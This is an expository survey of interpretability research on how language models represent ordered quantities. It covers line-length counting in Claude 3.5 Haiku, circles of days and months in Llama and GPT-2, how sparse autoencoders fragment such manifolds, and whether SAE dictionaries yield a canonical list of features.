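On a plain circle, neighbouring counts are only 2 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.9994 and a little noise would make them easy to mix up. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which increases the distance between neighbours. One can picture a curve in six dimensions as motion around three circles at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. Gurnee and colleagues found that curves built from such regular rotations account for at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

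The bending has a side effect called ringing. Ideally, the representation of each count would be similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to all others. When the curve has to fit into a few dimensions, the similarity becomes negative for counts further apart, then positive again for counts further apart still. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with no language model, where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest. Ringing is the interference that superposition produces between overlapping feature directions.

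### How attention heads build and compare the curves

The count starts from the lengths of tokens, which the model represents as soon as it reads them. For the first few tokens of a line, an attention head in the first layer attends to the last newline and contributes an estimate of that number of tokens times four, roughly the average length of a token in characters. One head does this for about four tokens, so its estimate is 16 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and raises the estimate if they are long or lowers it if they are short.

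The output of each of these heads lies almost along a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues report that these heads affect the count about four times as much as the blocks of neurons between them.

Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width. An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token, and it takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. In a boundary head, the query carries the count, and the key at the newline carries the width. Before the head acts, the probe directions for equal counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25 (1 would mean the same direction).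 Inside the head, the similarity rises to almost 1, and a count aligns best with a slightly larger width. The head has rotated one curve relative to the other, and it attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the two sets of directions are almost unrelated.

One boundary head isn't enough to distinguish the numbers of characters remaining, because the first head's output is about the same with 5 remaining as with 17. The model uses several heads, usually in sets of about three, each with a different rotation. One head's output changes most when 10 to 20 characters remain, and another's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of the heads' outputs forms a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

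### The decision to break the line

About 90 per cent of the way through the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along fairly flat curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. We can picture the two quantities as the axes of a chart. "Aluminum." is at 8 remaining and 10 needed, while "tin" is at 8 remaining and 4 needed. A straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

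Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it reached an area under the curve of 0.91. This means that, given one place where a newline belongs and one where it doesn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because Haiku mispredicts the next word.

Here, a simple linear boundary turns graded quantities into a sharp category. Unlike a rule that a heap starts at 500 grains, this boundary isn't arbitrary, because a word either fits on a line or doesn't. The model's answer is still a probability, however, and Gurnee and colleagues think the boundary can't be the whole mechanism, because many words consist of several tokens. They looked for a more thorough procedure, in which the model would move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline, but found no sign of it.

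### Interfering with the count

Gurnee and colleagues first deleted the character-count subspace at one early layer to test whether the model uses the count they had read from its activations. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect. A subspace can hold unrelated features in superposition, so deleting it may remove more than the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is present on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share the subspace.

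They then replaced the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. At three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for a different count. They made a matching change to the previous word, "also", to keep the two counts consistent. Changing the activation only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They got a similar result later in the model by replacing the number of characters remaining.

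The third test used what Gurnee and colleagues call visual illusions. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last newline also attend to the string "@@", which appears in files that list changes to computer code, where it makes sense to start counting from the "@@". When the researchers inserted the string into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it too, and the newline prediction failed. They also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and these were mostly pairs used in code, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

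The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, and its answer depended on how much text came after the "@@". "Characters since the last newline" is therefore a slightly inaccurate name for what the model tracks. It fits ordinary prose, but the model seems to track something closer to the number of characters since the last thing these heads use as a starting point. Feature activations on wrapped prose wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two descriptions always agree there.

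### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues speak of a *duality* of features and geometry, meaning that the ten features and the curve describe the same object, apart from reconstruction error. The model's computation on this object can also be described in both ways. For example, a boundary head can be treated as having a table of weights between count features and width features, or as rotating a curve.

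The discrete description, in terms of features, is true but needlessly complicated. If the count and the width each had ten features, describing one boundary head would take a table of 100 weights, and describing three would take 300. The geometric description needs one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the discrete description a *complexity tax*.

How much the curve shortens the description depends on how compactly we can specify the curve. A list of 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 numbers, while ten feature directions in the same space take only 60, plus a description of when each feature is active. The geometric description is shorter when a simple formula, such as the one for a helix, replaces the list of points, and when the same curve explains several steps of the computation at once.

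Finding the curve also took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using only probes and interventions, without success. They were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and they didn't expect to find the width only on newline tokens. The researchers learned from the features which variables to look for. But the features were hard to interpret at first, because dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines. Their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted the features' activity against known counts on text the researchers had wrapped themselves.

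That procedure needs a variable that researchers can already name and measure. It works for a character count, but it's hard to apply to a concept with no obvious scale. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied on features alone. They present the study as proof that such structure exists and call for methods that would find it automatically. They suspect the mechanism is so clean partly because they picked a task that is common in training text and that the model does well.

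The study offers some support for the idea that there is one right list of features. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop. Some features did split, with several covering the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters but responding most strongly to different line widths. Bhalla and colleagues expect less agreement in general, arguing that many different tilings can represent the same manifold equally well. This would explain why dictionaries from different training runs often differ.

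### Reproductions in open models

Only Anthropic has full access to the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether the result holds in models that anyone can examine. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested several families of open models on them. Google's Gemma-2 models predicted newlines with 71 to 78 per cent accuracy, but the GPT-2 family reached only 12 to 20 per cent. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m, with 410 million parameters, reached 64 per cent, while the much larger GPT-2-XL reached 20. Sinii and Balagansky think training data matters more.

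The models that did well had geometry similar to Haiku's. In Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions captured 97 per cent of the variance of the average activations, which lay along a smooth helix. The count was usually easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku, around the third to sixth layer. The helix made one turn about every 155 characters, according to the web version of the study, published by the researchers' employer, T-Tech. That is close to the line width. Because every line in the test had the same maximum width, the number of characters since the last newline rises almost exactly as the number remaining falls, so the probe results don't show which of the two a model represents. Anthropic avoided this problem by using a mix of widths.

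Sinii and Balagansky also found features that respond to one stretch of the line, such as one in Llama that is strongest near character 62. The peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. The automatic labels for these features often left out their role in counting, even when the labels sounded plausible. This is unsurprising for labels based on a feature's strongest examples, because the words near character 62 have only their position in common, which is hard to see in a short excerpt. Shi and colleagues also point out that a description of one such feature can identify a local region of the manifold without characterising the whole.

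Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used the helix to train Llama-3.1-8B. They first confirmed that deleting the three main dimensions of the count makes the model's line breaks much worse. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without telling the model where the newlines belonged. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the correct newlines reduced it to 4.6.

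The tidier helix doesn't seem to have caused most of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error barely changed, from 13.5 to 12.9. Training towards the helix must have changed something else, and they recovered much of the gain by copying other low-dimensional subspaces or activations from later layers. The helix is therefore part of how the model does the task, but a description of the helix alone would leave out some of what determines how well the model performs.

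Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar comparison between two curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When they asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words, three attention heads tracked how much of the sentence was left. One was most active early on, one from the middle and one right at the end, with overlapping ranges. The model also used these heads when it had to infer a length from earlier examples, as with strings of random characters. In that task, the current position and the target length lay on two curves that the heads aligned, as in Haiku.

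Not every ordered quantity gives such a clean result. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied four such quantities in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For the size of numbers in text, measured in powers of ten, the averages needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order. The SAE features that varied most with size had erratic profiles. None rose or fell steadily, but that alone proves little, because the counting features in Haiku don't either.

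A single dimension captured more than 90 per cent of the variance for bracket nesting depth, which Bassi and Tomar count as a one-dimensional manifold tiled by features. But in Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions, and only depth 0 was clearly different. This looks more like a yes-or-no distinction between text inside and outside brackets than a curve of depths, though there is also a weaker signal for nesting depth.

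## Days, years and colours in Llama 3.1

In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another. Two years later, Bhalla and colleagues asked whether SAEs, which describe activations with straight directions, can represent such curved shapes in a way people can read.

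### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and using PCA to see what shape the rebuilt activations formed. They expected such groups because of the SAE's sparsity penalty. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then both have to be active at most points. The penalty is lower if the SAE learns many directions in the plane and uses fewer of them at a time.

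A group of features doesn't always form a single object. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation divides it into independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place. The rotation must also not divide it into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds with one direction each. Real activations may not meet this definition exactly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how close they came. The groups for days, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

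The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar problems with months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. The researchers then replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day problems right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

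The forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the interesting part of this finding is the order of the days. Seven directions may be enough to rebuild the activations, but a bare list of them doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

### Activations as sums of points

In the model that Bhalla and colleagues propose for such shapes, an activation h is a sum of points on a few manifolds:

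h = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

For example, the activation for "a warm Tuesday" might be the sum of a point on a temperature curve and a point on the circle of days. When every manifold is a ray, each point is a direction multiplied by a strength, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

A point on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of two perpendicular directions u and v can be written as (cos θ)u + (sin θ)v. Only the angle θ varies, but writing the point down takes two directions. A helix also has one varying quantity and needs three directions. The number of directions, k, determines how many features an SAE needs for the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues use this formula as a working model and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

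### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE might represent a manifold in three ways. In *capture*, one fixed group of about k features reconstructs every point, and only their strengths change along the manifold. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own stretch, and activity passes from one feature to the next. In *dilution*, several features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually, so the whole manifold takes many more than k features, often ten times as many. Shattering and dilution are forms of *tiling*, in which features divide a manifold into local regions. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with about two active at a time on a six-dimensional curve, are closer to shattering.

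For the circle of days, with invented numbers for dilution, the three regimes would look like this:

| Regime | Features for the week | Active on Wednesday | Relation between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Active together |
| Shattering | 7 | 1 | Exclude each other |
| Dilution | 20 | 5 | Some active together, some exclusive |

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, but they differ in what a person learns from a single feature. A shattered feature might have the clear label "Wednesday". A diluted feature might be active from Tuesday to Friday, alongside four others with slightly different ranges. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, compares single features to the proverbial blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

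### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if exactly k of the dictionary's directions span the manifold's k-dimensional space, the reconstruction error is small, and the dictionary's *mutual coherence* is below 1/(2k − 1). Mutual coherence is the largest dot product between any two of the dictionary's directions, ignoring the sign. Under these conditions, the k features reconstruct the manifold by themselves, with an error at most a constant multiple of the original one.

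For a circle, k is 2 and the coherence must be below 1/3. For a helix, k is 3 and the limit is 1/5, so any two directions in the dictionary must be more than 78 degrees apart. A single pair of nearly identical directions anywhere in the dictionary violates the condition.

The theorem also concerns an idealised SAE. The proof replaces the trained encoder with a slower procedure that picks one direction at a time and checks what is left to explain after each choice. It also allows negative strengths, which a ReLU SAE cannot produce. Without negative strengths, an SAE with two perpendicular directions can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Three directions 120 degrees apart reach the whole circle, but their coherence is 0.5, which is the lowest possible for three directions in a plane and still above the limit. A different pair is active in each third of the circle, so even this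 small dictionary tiles the circle to some extent. The SAE's offset could move the circle within reach of two directions, but the SAE adds the same offset to every activation, including those with no day in them.

### A test with 48 known manifolds

The theorem doesn't show that training will find a suitable dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues first examined whether it does using artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They used eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise.

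The researchers trained top-k SAEs with 512 features on two million such points, with between 3 and 25 features active at a time. For each manifold, they kept the activations of only the few features whose directions best explained its contribution to the data, and measured how much of that contribution the SAE still reconstructed. A high score with only k features would indicate that the SAE had captured the manifold.

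Scores were best with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared features, and with more, many redundant features were active at each point, which is dilution. But k averages about 2.6 over the eight types of shape, so capturing all four manifolds in a data point should take about ten active features. The peak at four is therefore more likely to be a compromise than full capture. The experiment still shows that the same data can give captured or diluted manifolds depending on a setting the researcher chooses.

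### Nine concepts in Llama

For their test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used activations from layer 19 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied nine concepts: colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. For most of these, they filled in a template such as "They are 40 years old" with different values and recorded the activation at the last token. In PCA plots, the days formed a circle, the years a helix and the temperatures a line. The colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface along which hue and lightness varied.

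They also moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly, which suggests that the model's output depends on these shapes.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text: the standard type, which uses a sparsity penalty; JumpReLU; top-k; BatchTopK, which lets the number of active features vary between inputs; and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis covered only SAEs that accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations.

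As in the artificial test, Bhalla and colleagues measured how well a growing number of selected features reconstructed each concept's manifold. If the SAEs had captured the manifolds, the score would have levelled off at about k features. Instead, the average score across concepts and SAEs kept improving well beyond k. Individual features responded to limited ranges of values, and these ranges overlapped heavily. They classify the result as dilution because no small group of features represented a whole manifold and several features covered each region. Since the scores were averaged, an individual SAE could still have captured one of the simpler concepts.

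The years are a less obvious case of fragmentation. Most SAEs had some features for years with a particular last digit and others for the decade. Any last digit can go with any decade, so the two are close to independent. Under the test that Engels and colleagues proposed, independent parts should count as separate features. The helix of years might therefore combine a circle for the digit with a line for the decade, in which case separating them was correct.

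### Finding the groups again

Someone who wants to study a manifold spread over many features has to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but this can fail because features that jointly capture a manifold may be perpendicular to each other, and features that tile distant parts of it may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by when they are active, using the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

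The model first reduces each feature to a value s, which is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not. For two features, the probability of a particular combination is proportional to

exp(J s₁s₂ + r₁s₁ + r₂s₂)

The numbers r₁ and r₂ reflect how often each feature is active overall, and J is the coupling between them. If both r values are zero and J is 0.5, the two features are both on or both off about 2.7 times as often as only one is on. A negative J means that one tends to be off when the other is on.

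Each pair of features in the dictionary has a coupling, which is zero exactly when the two features are independent given all the others. This helps to remove indirect links. For example, a temperature feature and a day feature may often be active together because both are common in weather reports, but a feature for weather reports could account for that, leaving no coupling between them. An algorithm then looks for groups of features with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, because mutual exclusion is also evidence that features tile the same manifold.

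Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. Similarity of direction did not separate them clearly, although it had been enough to find the days in GPT-2. Nine features are too few to show that the Ising model is better in general.

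On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The method is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but the researchers call it "a workaround, not a solution". Many features respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of couplings. Dilution is also the hardest regime for the method, because positive and negative couplings mix within a group and the groups have no clear borders. The researchers therefore add a check that each group's activity is low-dimensional. A more basic problem is that SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, neither of which favours keeping a manifold's features together.

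### What each SAE design presupposes

How an SAE divides up a manifold depends partly on its encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* which shapes different encoders can pick out. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds some value, so the activations that switch it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

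They tested this on clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. Some clusters lay far enough from the centre for a straight line to separate them from the rest, and others lay closer in, where no line could. They scored features with F1, which combines the share of a concept's points that activate a feature with the share of the feature's activations that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never got above 0.5 on one that no line could.

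Top-k SAEs have more flexible boundaries, because features compete to be among the k strongest, but they use the same number of features on every input. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE accounted for 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a k that suits a simple concept is too small for a complicated one.

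Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose features respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts. Their experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts. If an activation is the sum of a day and a temperature, a learned point near it represents that combination, such as a warm Tuesday, and no point represents Tuesday alone. Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this result, and the SpaDE they trained on Llama explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

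In Llama, too, the borders between SAE features depend partly on the SAE's design. When Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature was strongest at each point in the space around the circle of days, top-k SAEs divided the space by angle and standard SAEs divided it with straight boundaries. These borders are therefore weak evidence about where any boundaries lie in Llama itself.

Goodfire has since proposed block-sparse featurizers, which replace single directions with groups of directions so that one unit can hold a curved shape. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that a group with room for a whole concept may not learn the whole concept in training, and proposes guiding training with labelled objects in images.

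### From fragmented manifolds to the right units

The finding that SAEs fragment manifolds doesn't by itself establish that geometric objects are the right units, as Bhalla and colleagues take them to be. They acknowledge that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must also preserve their geometry, so the information is still there but inconveniently arranged. They also started with concepts that they expected to form continuous shapes, so the nine examples can't show how much of Llama's activity has this form. In a footnote, they call the term "manifold" partly a convention and "partly hope", and leave open whether it will remain the right word.

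Different SAEs gave similar coordinates for the same manifold even when their individual features differed. This doesn't establish that the manifold is the real object and the features are not. All of these SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly accurately, so they would recover a similar overall shape whether or not the model uses it as a unit.

Interventions are better evidence. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the distance between two points on an activation manifold matches the distance between the output probabilities they produce. If that holds generally, researchers can use a manifold to predict how the model will behave between the examples they used to find it, which they can't do with a list of separate features.

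For the days of the week, however, a model may represent nothing between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found that the days cluster at seven points on the circle, but also that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Mistral's activation slightly towards the next day. They took this movement as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in Llama-3.1-8B and found little support for it. The time of day shifts the activation around the circle by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", cause shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one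 to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations between them on the circle either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed them more smoothly. A smooth response to steering late in a model is therefore weak evidence of a continuous representation. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19, so it is unclear how far this criticism applies to their results.

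If the days are seven separate states, an SAE with one feature for each day has the right units and hasn't broken up a continuous object. It would still leave out the order of the days.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but doesn't calculate by moving around it. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums and converts the result, 14, to February. This is compatible with the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues, since changing a month's position on the circle would change the number that goes into the sum.

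These results don't show that manifolds are the wrong units for every concept. Gupta and colleagues note that low sensitivity to small changes is not yet a reliable sign of a discrete state, and that the names of the days account for a substantial part of the pattern they found. They also tested days of the week, which have only seven values, and did not test colour, where points between the named colours could represent intermediate shades.

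## How finely to divide a concept

The researcher who trains an SAE chooses how many features it has. Seven is an obvious number for the days of the week, but most concepts have no obvious number. An SAE could have a single feature for all musical instruments, three for strings, brass and percussion, or one for every instrument. If a network contained a single correct list of features, a larger SAE should recover more of that list and keep the features that a smaller one had found.

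### Feature splitting

In their small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and it can produce many more than three features. Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

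Shi and colleagues point out that when a feature splits, the narrower features may match distinctions that the network makes, or they may only lower the SAE's training loss. The smaller dictionary can also mislead, because an SAE with too few features tends to merge things that often occur together, an error known as hedging.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test whether SAEs find such a list, they moved features between dictionaries and took individual features apart.

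### Stitching dictionaries together

The researchers trained eight SAEs on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, the researchers can replace the smaller SAE's corresponding features with the new one.

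Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by direction. They classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE has an average squared error of 3.29 on inputs where this feature is active and 2.70 on other inputs. In the larger SAE, the gap is half as big. Adding all the novel features reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10 per cent.

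None of the eight dictionaries was complete. The error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest, and even the last doubling in dictionary size reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14. Two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, also had a mixture of novel and familiar features.

Features are divided into novel and familiar by a threshold on similarity, which is a graded quantity. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after checking which values best predicted an improvement, so a feature with a similarity of 0.5 is novel in GPT-2 but familiar in Gemma. The choice of threshold affects the count of 657 but not the steady fall in error.

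### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some features in the larger SAEs each resembled several features of a smaller SAE. They looked like combinations, the opposite of what splitting would produce. To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which learns from another SAE's feature directions instead of a network's activations. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 SAE from about four of its own 2,304 features.

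The feature for Albert Einstein divided into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system divided into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check these divisions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the parts and asked which of five features they described. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so features in a large dictionary are, at least roughly, combinations of features from a small one.

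This is good evidence that the larger dictionary's features aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that their parts are atomic either. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-born physicists. A meta-SAE would also return a sum of a few directions even if the network didn't build its representation of Einstein from them.

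### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues use an example to show why a larger dictionary might combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine, one for each combination such as "blue square". Each input activates two of the six features but only one of the nine.

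If each of three colours and three shapes has its own perpendicular direction of length 1 and a strength of 1 when present, a blue square gives an activation of length √2, or about 1.41. Naming the colour takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and so does naming the shape. The total is about 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of the nine colour-shape compounds, which takes log₂ 9 bits.

| Dictionary | Features | Active per input | Total strength | Bits to name the case |
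|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours and 3 shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3.17 |
| Their compounds | 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.17 |
| 100 colours and 100 shapes | 200 | 2 | 2 | 13.29 |
| Their compounds | 10,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 13.29 |

Compounds give a sparser representation than parts, whether we count the active features or add up their strengths, as the standard SAE loss does. That loss does not penalise the 9,800 extra features in the last row, but someone who also has to store or read the dictionary would prefer the parts.

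The same arithmetic can make a base64 feature split. An SAE can describe a digit in base64 text as "base64" plus "digit", at a total strength of 2, or as "base64 digit", at 1.41. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result for the standard loss: in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another particular feature is also active. A feature for base64 digits would break this rule if the general base64 feature stayed active alongside it. Splitting is therefore no evidence that the network lacks the general concept, since the loss would break up the hierarchy anyway. (The rule also helps explain feature absorption, where the general feature falls silent on some of its inputs.)

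Dorrell's analysis also implies that widening the dictionary keeps splitting features until, in the limit, every ray in the data has its own. Two activations then share a feature only if they point in exactly the same direction. These results describe ideal solutions, which a trained SAE may not reach.

### The case for a single list

A correct list might exist even if the loss doesn't reveal it. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a form of the linear representation hypothesis in which there is a list of M directions, at most K are active at a time, and their strengths can be worked out from the activation. They prove that, under these assumptions, the list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active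 features on some inputs.

The proof also requires that every combination of K features occurs and that their strengths vary freely. The colours and shapes don't meet the first requirement, because no input is both red and blue, so a dictionary of compounds can describe them exactly with one active feature instead of two. Many human categories exclude each other in the same way, which makes this requirement hard to meet.

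A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold the whole list. If the number of active features is suitable, they recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Of the features in SAEs of roughly 4,000, about 70 per cent had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features.

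Peng and colleagues also found general features that disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further. The two theories assume different training objectives, which could explain why this seems to conflict with Dorrell's result. Dorrell's objective penalises the total strength of active features, so keeping a general feature active always adds to the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit only the number of active features, so an extra one within that limit adds no penalty. The return of general features is therefore a reason to check how an SAE was trained before attributing a split to its size.

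Results from different random seeds give less support to a single list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features recurred. They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model uses. By contrast, Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of features had a close counterpart in another of their GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their SAEs were smaller and used a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than the top-k design.

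Features that don't recur across training runs may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that stable features are mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. The unstable features also lie in subspaces that do recur, so two training runs can find the same subspace but divide it along different directions. This fits the claim by Peng and colleagues that common features are the ones an SAE recovers reliably, but there is still no unique list of the other features.

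Even the number of features can depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. In a network with 64 neurons trained on three small logic tasks, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every size tested. Researchers can tell that the second result is wrong because they know roughly how many meaningful features to expect on such a task, but they don't know this for a large language model.

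### Counting the bits

Another measure of simplicity might be a better guide to dictionary size than sparsity. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose *description length*, the number of bits needed to send someone the activations using the SAE. The message contains the dictionary and the feature strengths for each activation. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one with the shortest message.

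They also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. A dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could study them all.

For a single activation, they estimate the length as at most

L × (B + log₂ D)

where L is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is the dictionary size. A GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE a little, because its reconstruction loses 7 per cent of the variance.

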